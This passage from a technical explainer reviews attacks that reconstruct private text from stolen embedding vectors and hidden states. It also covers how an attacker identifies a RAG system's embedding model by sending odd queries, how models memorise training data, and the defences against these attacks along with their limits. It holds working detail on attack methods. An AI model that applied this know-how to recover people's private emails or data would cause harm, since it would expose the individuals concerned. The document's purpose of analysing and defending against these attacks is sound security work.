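
### Query access without a stock of pairs

An attacker who can query the embedding model can search for the text directly instead of using an inverter. ZSInvert builds its guess one token at a time. An ordinary language model proposes likely next tokens, which keeps the guesses readable. The attacker then embeds each extended text and keeps only those whose vectors are closest to the stolen one for the next step.

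The search runs in stages because the attacker starts with no idea of the subject:

1. The attacker prompts the language model with "tell me a story" and runs the guided search, which produces a rough text on roughly the right topic.
2. The attacker asks for a sentence similar to that text and runs the search again, so that it explores variations on the best guess so far.
3. A correction model reads the guesses and predicts the original text. Its output becomes the starting point for another round of stage 2.

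The correction model does not take the vector as input, so the attacker can train it once and use it against any embedding model. Training took ten minutes and used guesses for 400 documents, all from vectors made by the embedding model Contriever. On 32-token passages from a search engine, the correction model raised token F1 for GTR-base from 32 to 54, although it had not trained on guesses from GTR-base vectors. Final scores across four embedding models ranged from 50 to 60.

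The correction also lowered the cosine similarity for GTR-base, from 0.94 to 0.87. The uncorrected guesses were therefore closer to the target embedding but shared fewer words with the original text. An attacker who relied on cosine alone would have kept the worse text. Vec2Text, which was trained on millions of pairs, had an F1 of 99 on Wikipedia passages of the same length from the same embedding model, so an attacker who avoids the training loses nearly half of that score.

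*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* describes ZSInvert as needing many fewer queries than Vec2Text, but this depends on how many vectors the attacker has. ZSInvert's search keeps 30 texts and tries 30 next tokens for each, giving 900 candidates per step. If the attacker embeds all of them, as the published algorithm does, one pass over a 32-token text takes about 28,000 queries, and the nine rounds in the main test take about 250,000. Vec2Text needs 5 million queries for training but only about 3,200 per text after that. ZSInvert therefore needs fewer queries in total for up to about 20 texts, and Vec2Text would need fewer beyond that.

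### What a model judge counts as a leak

The researchers also tested ZSInvert on the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from an energy company. They used the first 32 tokens of each email and left out the correction stage. GPT-4 classified 82% to 92% of the reconstructions as leaking information, depending on the embedding model. The 92% rate was for the embedding model with the lowest token F1, 22.

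GPT-4 received the original email and the reconstruction, and had to answer yes or no to whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. Even if an attacker reconstructed Ruth's email only as "customer unhappy about a medical order", GPT-4 could fairly answer yes. It would also answer yes to a version with her full name and address, and both would count equally toward the percentage.

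The researchers reported no control. They could have paired each original email with the reconstruction of a different one and counted how often GPT-4 still answered yes. Business emails have a lot in common, such as greetings, meetings and requests for approval, so that rate might be well above zero. GPT-4 could also compare the reconstruction with the original to find the parts that match, while a thief has only the reconstruction and may not know which parts to believe.

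Some of the printed examples would still worry the people who wrote the emails. ZSInvert produced a garbled message of congratulations on a promotion to "MD" from one vector, and the original email was about that promotion. It recovered the place name St Lucie, a print job and a remark about a picture making money from another. The 82% to 92% is best read as the share of emails from which the attack recovered at least something, often the topic. It does not measure how often the attack recovered a name, date or amount correctly.

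### Zero2Text and its comparison with other methods

Zero2Text also builds a text one token at a time, but it embeds most of its candidates with a second model on the attacker's own computer. The attacker submits a small selection of candidates to the victim's model, compares the returned vectors with the local ones, and fits a matrix W that converts local vectors into the victim's format. The attacker then uses W to predict the vectors the victim's model would give for the other candidates. ALGEN converts in the opposite direction, from the victim's format to the attacker's.

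The fitting method is ridge regression. If the rows of E are the local vectors for the candidates submitted so far and the rows of Ẽ are the victim's vectors for the same texts, then

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀẼ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, 0.1 in the experiments. Without λ, this would be the least-squares formula that ALGEN uses. That formula fails early in the search, when there are fewer submitted texts than numbers in a vector, because EᵀE then has no inverse. Adding λI makes the inverse exist. It also penalises large entries in W, which keeps W from fitting the first few texts too closely.

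The attack scores each candidate by adding the likelihood of its latest token under the language model to the similarity between the vector W predicts for it and the stolen vector, with both on a common scale. The weight on similarity depends on how well W predicted the vectors in the latest batch, so the language model's likelihood counts for more when W is unreliable. After each step, the attacker refits W and submits fewer candidates. A text takes about 2,180 queries on average, which contain about 14,000 tokens in total because many are only a few words long. In the same comparison, Vec2Text used about 3,100 queries and 83,000 tokens per text.

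Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text achieved a 1.8-fold gain in ROUGE-L and a 6.4-fold gain in BLEU-2, which counts shared single words and two-word sequences. Each gain is over a different method. On embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of 26.1, compared with 14.8 for ALGEN. Its BLEU-2 score was 16.4, compared with 2.6 for Vec2Text without its corrector.

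Both methods compared with Zero2Text had only 1,000 training pairs. *ALGEN* used the same number in its own main tests, but Vec2Text normally uses 5,000 times as many, and its printed output here is close to gibberish. The 6.4-fold gain shows that Vec2Text fails without enough data, but not how Zero2Text compares with a fully trained Vec2Text, which the experiment did not include.

The comparison with ALGEN is fairer but still uneven. ALGEN made no queries after its first 1,000, while Zero2Text made about 2,180 for every text, or more than 400,000 over a test set of 200. Kim and colleagues did try ALGEN with up to 5,000 pairs, but its improvement levelled off, so more queries might not have closed the gap. They did not test ZSInvert, the existing method that assumes the same access as Zero2Text.

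Zero2Text's clearest advantage is that it works about equally well on different types of text. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it scored a ROUGE-L of 25.6 on both search-engine passages and biomedical articles. ZSInvert's correction model, by contrast, learned from the same collection of passages that its main test used. A score of 25.6 is still far from a faithful copy. In one example in the paper, Zero2Text correctly named BACnet, a communication standard for buildings, and described what it was for, but mostly in different words from the original. An attacker would learn the subject and perhaps an unusual name, but could not rely on the details.

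### Stolen vectors from an unknown model

All these methods need either some matching text or access to the victim's embedding model. An attacker with neither can still use the relative positions of the stolen vectors. Two good embedding models may represent the same sentence with very different numbers, but they tend to place the same sentences close together. Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, uses this similarity to translate vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one, where existing inversion methods work.

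The attacker needs a large set of stolen vectors and a set of ordinary public texts in the same language, which the attacker embeds with a model of their choice. The stolen vectors don't have to come from any of these texts. The translator has separate adapters for each embedding model and a shared network between them. An input adapter converts a stolen vector into a common format, the shared network processes it, and an output adapter converts the result into the known model's format. Another pair of adapters handles the opposite direction.

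Without matching pairs, training cannot compare a translation with the right answer, so it relies on indirect requirements:

- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that pass as genuine.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other model's format and back should return to where it started. If F₁ translates one way and F₂ the other, training minimises |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|².
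- **Distance preservation.** Two vectors that are similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

The first two requirements are not enough, because a translator could meet both while turning every medical email into a plausible vector for a football report, and the reverse. The translated set as a whole would look genuine, and translating back would undo the swap perfectly. The third requirement is needed because such a swap would change many of the distances between medical emails and texts on other subjects. When Jha and colleagues left out any one of the three requirements, matching accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

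Vec2vec's top-1 accuracy is the share of texts whose translated vector is closest to the known model's vector for the same text, out of 8,192 candidates. On text like the training data, it ranged from 82% to 100%. Some of the perfect scores are unremarkable because the two models had a common ancestor and their vectors matched without translation. But from Stella to GTR-base, two unrelated models, accuracy was about 100% with vec2vec and zero without it.

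The translators, which had trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia, did much worse on medical records. On MIMIC-III notes, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60% and was below 15% in most cases. This is far better than chance, about one in 8,000, but most translated vectors still ended up nearer to another patient's note. Jha and colleagues also tried to identify diseases by comparing translated vectors with 2,673 disease descriptions. Between unrelated models, one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9% to 36% of records.

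The attack's accuracy depends heavily on the number of stolen vectors. Jha and colleagues used a million vectors from the known model, which an attacker can easily generate, and varied the number from the unknown one. For one pair of unrelated models, top-1 accuracy was 1% with 10,000 stolen vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million. A small company's mailbox might not contain enough vectors on its own for the attack to work well, but an index that pools the mail of two hundred companies would probably contain far more than enough.

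Training is also unreliable. In 15 runs from different random starts, only 3 reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed when the models were unrelated, compared with 14 of 15 when they were related. For their main results, Jha and colleagues chose the best of several runs, which they identified using the true matches. A thief would not have those matches and would have to judge from indirect signs, such as whether the reconstructed texts made sense.

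*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed much of this difficulty with a simpler method. It sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. It then looks for the matching between the two sets of clusters that makes these similarities agree best. In both models, for instance, a cluster about medicine should be closer to one about biology than to one about football. The method uses the matched clusters as landmarks to pair individual vectors roughly, then fits a rotation to those pairs. It applies the rotation, pairs the vectors more accurately, fits a new rotation, and repeats.

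Top-1 accuracy was 96% to 100% for every pair of models, including those on which vec2vec had performed poorly. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. The method used about 26,000 vectors from each model, about half as many as vec2vec had succeeded with. However, Dar took both sets of texts from the same Wikipedia-based collection and did not test medical records or emails. It remains unknown how well the method works when the attacker's public texts differ from the stolen ones, as they usually do after a theft.

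Matching vectors correctly does not produce readable text, so Jha and colleagues applied ZSInvert to translated vectors from 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of models, a GPT-4o judge found a leak in 80% of the emails. The judge answered the same yes-or-no question about "any information", so the same doubts apply, and with only 50 emails the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The printed reconstructions are vague. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval became a fragment about an "upcoming expense statement" with a garbled date. Another email, which gave John a list of trades, became a remark that future transactions might await "John G". Both reconstructions show the subject, and the second shows a first name, but neither contains the kind of detail that would identify Ruth's address.

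### Identifying the embedding model

A thief who learns which embedding model produced the vectors can skip translation and use one of the stronger attacks. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed how to identify the model from search results alone. The attacker sees only which documents the system returns for a query, in no particular order, and doesn't see any vectors or similarity scores.

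The attacker also needs the documents that the system searches, so the attack assumes a public collection such as a set of manuals or an encyclopedia. The attacker indexes the collection with every embedding model that the system might be using. Each query then goes to the real system and to all the copies, and the attacker compares the results using the Jaccard index, the number of documents that two sets share divided by the number in either:

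J = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Suppose the real system returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and a copy returns 1, 2 and 4. They share two of four documents, so J is 0.5 and the attacker rules out the copy's model. A copy with the right model and the same settings would always return the same documents as the real system, so J would be 1. The attacker continues until only one candidate is left.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 embedding models on about 7,400 documents. When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically written questions could each distinguish all the models. With five documents, 4,547 could, because longer lists have more room to differ. Odd queries worked even better, with success for all 11 strings of random letters, all 11 instructions such as "Short answer only", and all 11 questions about the system itself. In a working RAG application, the language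 model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the application still displayed the retrieved documents.

The method also appeared to work with a reranker, a second model that re-orders the candidate documents before the system returns them. But the experiment measured only how many wrong models a query ruled out. A reranker can change which documents the right model returns, so an attacker whose copies lacked the same reranker might rule out the right model.

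One defence is to return only documents above a minimum similarity. At a threshold of 0.5, none of the odd queries worked, but 580 of the written questions still did. At 0.75, only eight of the written questions worked. How many relevant documents a threshold removes depends on the embedding model. A threshold of 0.6 removed nearly all of them for one multilingual model. For another model, whose scores are all high, 0.75 removed almost nothing, so it probably gives that model very little protection. The system can also hide the retrieved documents, but then users can't check where an answer came from.

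Ruth's emails are not public, so an attacker could not run this test on them directly. But the supplier's agent may also search published product manuals, and a company would probably use the same embedding model for both, so the attacker could run the test on the manuals instead. The list of candidates has to include the right model, which is plausible for a commercial service because providers publish which models they offer.

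### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

An embedding compresses a whole text into one vector. Inside a language model, each token of the prompt has its own vector at every layer, called a hidden state. These vectors normally stay in the computer's memory, but a company that splits a model across several machines sends them between those machines. Anyone who intercepts them gets far more numbers than an embedding provides.

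An attacker who has the model's weights as well as a leaked hidden state can search for the prompt. The attacker puts an adjustable vector in place of an unknown token, runs the model, and changes the vector to reduce the difference between the resulting hidden state and the leaked one. The attacker replaces the vector with a real token only at the end, after checking several of the nearest candidates. Converting to a real token at every step is faster but gives the attacker less information about the search's progress. A large difference after the final replacement is a sign that the recovered text is wrong.

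This method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when tested on ten-token passages of web text in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Checking more candidates for each token raised the figure to 97.5%. The method failed mostly on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly, so even an imperfect result would probably reveal names and places. These figures may not hold for agents, whose prompts are often thousands of tokens long and whose models are much larger.

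## Protecting stored vectors

The cheapest way to protect a vector is to add a small random amount to each of its numbers before storing it. Morris and colleagues tried this against Vec2Text in 2023, replacing each vector φ(x) with

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε, where ε ~ N(0, 1)

ε is a fresh random draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution for every number, and λ sets the size of the noise. They attacked 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base, using ten correction rounds. They measured the noise's effect on search with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system ranks the relevant documents in its first ten results.

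| Noise level λ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2Text's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 lowered search's score by 2% and Vec2Text's by 87%. In the main text, Morris and colleagues write that a level of 0.1 preserves search and lowers BLEU by 10%, but the full results in their appendix show this at 0.001 and show that search stops working at 0.1.

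Search tolerates some noise in stored vectors because each score depends only on how far the vector points in the query's direction. Suppose a vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number moves the vector by about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, but typically by only about 0.01 in the query's direction. An inverter depends on fine detail in all 768 directions, so the full 0.28 affects it. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise is 2.8 times as long as the vector, and the scores shift enough to scramble the search ranking.

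The usable range of noise levels is narrow. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that search quality on a collection of scientific abstracts fell by 5% at a noise level of 0.01 and by 15% at 0.02.

### Learning to remove the noise

Morris and colleagues trained their 2023 inverter only on clean vectors, and acknowledged that one trained with noise might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an attack, called DAEI. The attacker can query the embedding service but receives only noisy vectors.

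Simply training Vec2Text on noisy vectors helps little, because its correction step subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one and both now contain noise. If z and ẑ are the two clean vectors, the corrector receives

(z + ε₁) − (ẑ + ε₂) = (z − ẑ) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add. Each number in the difference has a noise variance of 2σ² instead of σ², where σ is the noise level. With 768 numbers and σ = 0.01, the noise in one vector has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference has a length of about √2 times that, or 0.39. As the guess improves, z − ẑ shrinks towards zero but the noise length stays at about 0.39, so the corrector increasingly edits the text in response to noise.

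If the service draws new noise each time, an attacker can shrink ε₂ by embedding the same guess repeatedly and averaging the results. Ten repeats would bring 0.39 down to about 0.29 and let the attacker estimate σ to within about 1%. The noise in the stolen vector would remain, because the attacker has only one copy of that vector.

DAEI therefore passes both vectors through a denoiser, a network h that takes a noisy vector y and estimates the clean one. A denoiser normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean vectors by minimising |h(y) − z|². Without any clean vectors, Wang and colleagues minimise a quantity that Charles Stein published in 1981 and that has the same average value:

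|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² div h(y) − nσ²

Here n is the number of entries in the vector. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how much each output number changes when the matching input number changes. The first term keeps the output close to the noisy input, and the second penalises the network for copying that input's random fluctuations. For a denoiser that returns y unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is n, so the total is nσ², which equals the average squared error of leaving the noise in. Training can therefore rank denoisers without using a clean vector, as long as the noise is Gaussian and the attacker knows σ.

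The inverter and corrector then train on denoised vectors, and a joint training stage adjusts the denoiser to preserve the information the inverter uses. The table gives BLEU scores at a noise level of 0.01, with token F1 in brackets. GTE-base, like GTR-base, is an embedding model that anyone can download.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, no noise in the vectors | 62.5 (86.6) | 43.9 (76.2) |
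| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 (50.1) | 8.5 (32.2) |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 (58.1) | 12.5 (39.6) |
| DAEI | 48.8 (77.2) | 31.5 (63.4) |

Wang and colleagues report a 154% relative improvement in BLEU, from 19.2 to 48.8. The noise still weakened the attack, with DAEI reaching 78% of the noise-free score on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base. All these scores are probably somewhat low, because the inverters were trained on texts of up to 128 tokens and tested on texts of at most 32, a mismatch that also reduced Vec2Text's performance in the 2025 reproduction.

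DAEI also worked on some unfamiliar material. On medical exam questions, it had a BLEU score of 48.7, compared with 17.4 for Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors. On news articles, it scored only 7.9, but Vec2Text scored only 10.2 there even without noise. Varying the noise level gives little protection, because an attack trained at 0.01 still scored 39.7 at 0.02. Wang and colleagues did not count the names or numbers recovered, so it is unclear how often the attack would recover a detail such as Ruth's address.

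Many thieves would have an easier task than the thief in this experiment. If the company uses a downloadable embedding model, a thief can make clean vectors, add noise to them, and train an ordinary denoiser on the pairs.

### Noise against other attacks

Noise at 0.01 had little effect on ZSInvert, which searches for the text token by token. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* reports a token F1 of 50 to 60 across four embedding models at that level, about the same as without noise, and 30 to 38 at 0.1. The researchers did not measure how the noise affected retrieval. They relied on the 2023 figures for GTR-base, which show a loss of 2% of retrieval performance at 0.01 and almost all of it at 0.1.

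Wang and colleagues got a much lower F1 for ZSInvert, only 15 on GTR-base with noise of 0.01. Their attacker could query only the noisy embedding model, while the attacker in the original test had the clean one. That may explain most of the gap, since a random shift of 0.01 in each similarity can be larger than the difference in similarity between two candidate tokens.

With the clean model, even simple guessing can defeat noise at this level. In the earlier worked example, Ruth's sentence and a version with the wrong surname and house number had a cosine similarity of 0.995, which puts their vectors 0.1 apart when both have length 1. The noise along the line between the two vectors is typically 0.01, a tenth of the gap. An attacker who embeds both versions and picks the one closer to the stolen vector would be wrong less than once in a million attempts.

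Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on comparisons of this kind. For vectors, researchers often use a version in which the limit depends on distance. A noise-adding procedure M satisfies it if, for any two vectors v and v′ and any output y,

Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^(ε|v − v′|) × Pr[M(v′) = y]

where Pr stands for probability density. If ε is small, the output is almost as likely under one text as under the other, so it gives an attacker little reason to prefer either. This is a guarantee against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The 2023 result for Gaussian noise was only evidence that one inverter failed. But a guarantee with a large ε can be too weak to matter.

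Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text, an inversion attack that needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, against two differential privacy defences that add noise to embeddings. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack's BLEU-1 score, which measures single-word overlap with the original text, was 35.4 without a defence, 34 to 35 with the weakest noise and about 20 with the strongest. They concluded that differential privacy doesn't adequately protect embeddings, but they did not report how either noise level affected search.

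The size of the noise gives a rough idea of whether search would still work. One of the two procedures adds Laplace noise whose average length is the number of dimensions divided by ε. At the strongest setting, that length is 4, compared with 1 for the vectors themselves. This is about 0.1 per dimension across 1,536 dimensions, the level at which search collapsed in the 2023 test. At the weakest setting, the noise is about 0.006 per dimension, and search would probably still work. The settings that badly weakened Zero2Text are therefore probably too strong for any company to use, although the two tests used different embedding models.

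Even the strongest setting gave almost no formal privacy guarantee. It corresponds to an ε of 384, which means that for two texts whose vectors are 0.1 apart, one could be up to 5 × 10¹⁶ times as likely as the other to produce a given output. Lowering that factor to 2 would require an ε of about 7 and noise over 200 times as long as the vector.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) argues that adding heavy noise in every dimension causes much of the damage to search. Its proposed mechanism learns which dimensions are sensitive for a concept the user names and adds more noise to those. The company therefore has to know in advance what it wants to hide. If it named health, the dimensions that encode Ruth's insulin pump would get heavy noise, but those that encode her address might get very little.

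### Rounding the numbers

Quantisation stores each number with less precision, which many databases already do to save space. Seputis and colleagues tested an 8-bit version in their 2025 reproduction of Vec2Text. It rounds each number in a vector to a whole multiple of 1/127 of the vector's largest number. If the largest is 0.127, for example, 0.0364 becomes 0.036.

On five search datasets, this defense lowered NDCG@10 by at most 0.005. Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments and from 63.1 to 20.7 on medical documents. On Quora questions, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Those questions are short, so of the five datasets, they most resemble the notes and queries that agents store.

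The large drops are puzzling because the rounding errors are small. In a vector of length 1 whose largest number is 0.2, the typical rounding error is about 0.0005, and Gaussian noise twice that size lowered BLEU by only a tenth in the 2023 test. Seputis and colleagues do not explain the difference, and a company should probably wait for someone to repeat the result before relying on it.

Rounding is also predictable, so an attacker who has the embedding model can still confirm a correct guess by rounding its vector in the same way and checking that it exactly matches the stored one. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train an inverter on rounded vectors, though they did not test this.

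### Changing what the vector represents

Random noise damages useful and private information alike. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, tried to separate the two with Eguard, a network that turns each vector into a new one of the same length. Eguard is trained to keep the new vector useful for tasks such as classification while lowering its mutual information with the text, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Mutual information is hard to calculate for words, so a second network first encodes the text as continuous numbers.

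Liu and colleagues report that Eguard protected over 95% of tokens from inversion and that results on four tasks were over 98% consistent with those from the original vectors. They also report that it still gave significant protection against an attacker who has a copy of Eguard and trains an inverter on its output. The inverter they describe generates text in one pass, as GEIA does, without Vec2Text's rounds of correction. The 95% figure also counts all tokens equally, although a leaked token could be a surname. A company would have to measure separately how well its own search ranks documents with the protected vectors, because the four tasks don't establish that.

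Shadow Queries, a method from Feng and colleagues, stores the vectors of ten questions or phrases that someone might use to find a document, in place of the document's own vector. A language model writes the ten. The company embeds them, shuffles their vectors among those of other documents, and keeps a list of which vector belongs to which document. For Ruth's email, one phrase might be "customer received cracked insulin pump". A search that lands near any of the ten vectors retrieves the email.

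Shadow Queries changed NDCG@10 by between -0.075 and +0.038 across ten datasets, with the largest losses on the arguments and the Quora questions. The database must also store ten vectors for each document. Feng and colleagues measured leakage with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words between the reconstruction and the document. Vec2Text's average score was 91 without a defence, 40 with Gaussian noise at 0.01, and 27 with Shadow Queries.

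They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. This attacker inverts a stored vector and its nine nearest neighbours, hoping they come from the same document, and asks a language model to piece the document together. The average score rose to 34, and the highest on any dataset was 45. The comparison with noise is uneven because the attack on noisy vectors, unlike DAEI, did not adapt to the noise.

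Low word overlap may also hide the most important leak. Together, the ten queries contained between 48% and 80% of the document's tokens, depending on the dataset. The queries are short, and Vec2Text inverts short texts best. If employees need to find Ruth's email by her name, at least one query has to include her name, and inverting that query's vector would reveal it. The tests used only Vec2Text and documents cut to 32 tokens, and they did not count names.

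### Secret transformations and encrypted search

A company can also transform all its vectors in a way that only it knows. The simplest version multiplies every vector by the same secret number. Feng and colleagues treat this as no defence, because dividing a vector by its length removes the effect of the secret number. If the number is 5, (2, 2, 1) becomes (10, 10, 5), and dividing either vector by its length gives (0.67, 0.67, 0.33).

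A secret rotation is harder to undo. The company multiplies every vector by a matrix T that changes directions but preserves lengths and angles, and it rotates each query in the same way. Since (Ta) · (Tb) = a · b, similarities stay the same and search results don't change. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested a random 768 × 768 rotation on 500 vectors. Vec2Text's ROUGE-L, which scores shared words in order, was 7.3 on the rotated vectors and 20.7 on unprotected ones. An attacker who found T in the server's configuration files reversed the rotation and scored 21.5.

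Someone without those files might still work out T. If they had 768 suitable pairs of text and rotated vector, and access to the original embedding model, they could compute T exactly with the least-squares formula that ALGEN uses. Dar's mini-vec2vec fits a rotation between two sets of vectors without any pairs, so a thief with enough vectors and similar public texts might not need them.

A learned transformation may be harder to reverse than a rotation. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) describes STEER, which converts vectors into the space of a different embedding model. With STEER, Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 52.5 to between 0.8 and 2.6, while the share of relevant documents among the first 300 results fell by about 1%. But to a thief, the converted vectors resemble vectors from an unknown model, which ALGEN and vec2vec are designed to handle and Vec2Text is not.

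Ordinary encryption makes vectors unreadable on a stolen disk, but the server normally has to decrypt them to search. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity between vectors of length 1 needs only those two operations, so the server can compute encrypted scores for an encrypted query and return them to the company, which holds the key. Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh proposed this approach for text embeddings in 2022.

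The main drawback is speed. Each encrypted operation takes far longer than an ordinary one, and because the scores are encrypted too, the server cannot use the usual shortcuts for skipping unlikely records. Comparing a question with a million vectors of 1,024 numbers each takes about a billion multiplications, although some schemes can process thousands of numbers at once. The delay might be acceptable for a small archive of medical letters but is a serious obstacle for an agent that searches its memory at every step.

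In return, the company gets protection that does not depend on which inverters researchers have tried. An attacker without the key would have to break the encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. Eguard, Shadow Queries and rounding do not rely on such problems, so a new attack could remove their protection, as happened to much of the protection from Gaussian noise between 2023 and 2026.

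### Access, deletion and query limits

Noise and rounding do not stop another customer from getting Ruth's email by asking the agent, because the search still finds the record and the system fetches the original text. Morris and colleagues advise protecting embeddings the same way as raw text. The usual measures for raw text also work against attackers, like this customer, whom noise and rounding do not stop.

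| Measure | Whom it stops or slows | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, rounding, Eguard or Shadow Queries | A thief with a ready-made inverter | A thief who adapts the attack, to varying degrees |
| Secret rotation | A thief with only the vectors | Anyone who finds the matrix or can work it out |
| Encryption on disk | A thief who copies the disk without the key | The operator or an intruder on the running server |
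| Homomorphic encryption | The operator and thieves | Anyone who has the key |
| Ownership check on every search | Other users and customers | The operator and thieves |
| Separate index and key for each customer | Other customers, and a thief who gets only one key | An operator who holds all the keys |
| Deletion of text and vectors | Anyone who breaks in later | Anyone who already has a copy |
| Limits on embedding queries | An outsider attacking a private embedding model | Anyone who can run the model |

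The database should limit the search to records the user may see before it ranks them. If it checks ownership afterwards, the ten nearest records may all belong to other people, and the user gets no results. A developer may also forget the check in one type of query. If each customer has a separate index, that mistake exposes a customer's records only to that customer's own users. A thief who breaks into one index also gets fewer vectors, which matters because vec2vec was nearly useless with 10,000 stolen vectors in the earlier tests but worked well with 50,000.

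Neither measure protects against the operator of a hosted store. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* advises companies not to put embeddings in a service they do not fully trust. Running the database in-house removes the outside operator, but the company is still responsible for its own administrators.

Query limits slow some attacks much more than others. Suppose a private embedding service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. Collecting Vec2Text's 5 million training pairs would take one account more than 13 years. Zero2Text, at about 2,180 queries per text, would need a little over two days for each vector, and ALGEN could collect its 1,000 pairs in one day. Vec2vec needs no queries to the victim's model. The limit also has to leave room for legitimate use, since a company may embed millions of chunks when it first loads its archive. If the model is public, an attacker can avoid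 the company's limit by downloading the model or opening an account with the same provider.

Deletion protects people only if it removes everything derived from the text. When Ruth asks the company to erase her email, an administrator can find the copies much more easily if every record includes the identifier of its source.

The database may then keep the vector anyway. Many vector stores use an HNSW index, a network of links between neighbouring vectors that a search follows. Removing a vector would break some of these links, so databases often just mark it as deleted and leave it out of results. The 500 vectors in the rotation test had only been marked as deleted, and Vec2Text could still partly reconstruct their texts.

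*Ghost Vectors* recommends encrypting stored vectors with a key that the system replaces at regular intervals. With each new key, the system has to re-encrypt the vectors still in use and then destroy the old key. Deleted vectors that remain on the disk, encrypted with the old key, then become unreadable. So do old backups, unless someone backed up the key with them.

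## How memorised training text comes out of a model

Protecting stored vectors does not help if a model has also memorised Ruth's email, and nobody can find the email by inspecting the weights. Lemley and Cooper explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) that even the people who build a model typically don't know what it retains or where. Researchers therefore study memorisation by prompting the model and comparing its output with the training data. This method only reveals text that the tested prompts elicit, and a model may have memorised passages that no known prompt elicits.

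### Why some sequences become so probable

Training pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the correct token is "Calder", the push is nine times as large when its probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.9. Hard-to-predict details such as names, addresses and order numbers therefore get the largest pushes. One push is seldom enough for the model to memorise a passage, because many later updates from other text may partly undo it. If the passage keeps recurring, the pushes add up until each token is almost certain to be followed by the next.

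Most passages have so many plausible continuations that any particular one is extremely improbable. With a memorised passage, nearly all the probability falls on one continuation or a few close variants. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a model to have even a 0.1% chance of producing 50 particular tokens, it must give them an average probability of about 0.87 each (the geometric mean). No more than three of the 50 could have a probability as low as 0.1, even if the other 47 were certain.

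In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested the effect of repetition. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in separate runs, changing only how many copies the training data contained. They recovered none of the 50 with one copy of each, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. Because the values were the same in every run, the rise can't be explained by some values being easier to recover than others.

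Larger models memorise more of the same text. Cooper and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on passages from *The Great Gatsby*, counting a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly or with small changes. The model with 7 billion weights had 240 extractable passages, the 13-billion model had 535, and the 70-billion model had 4,324. One likely reason is that a larger model has more room for details that follow no general rule, but the experiment did not test the cause.

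### The 50-token test

The standard test starts with 100 tokens of known training text. The researcher prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether the next 50 it writes match the rest exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common method in both academic research and companies' reports on new models. The model usually takes its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so the result is either yes or no.

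Fifty tokens is about 38 words. A model could write "thank you for getting in touch" without having memorised anyone's email, but it is very unlikely to produce 38 particular words in a row by chance.

The test is less good at showing what an attacker could do. An attacker who wants Ruth's address is unlikely to have the 50 tokens before it, unless her email quotes a standard form, but may not need them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that prompting with the true preceding text usually underestimated how much personal data a model had memorised, and it recommends treating the result as a lower bound. The test also works badly on chatbots, which can fail it on text they have memorised because they tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

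### What repeated sampling adds

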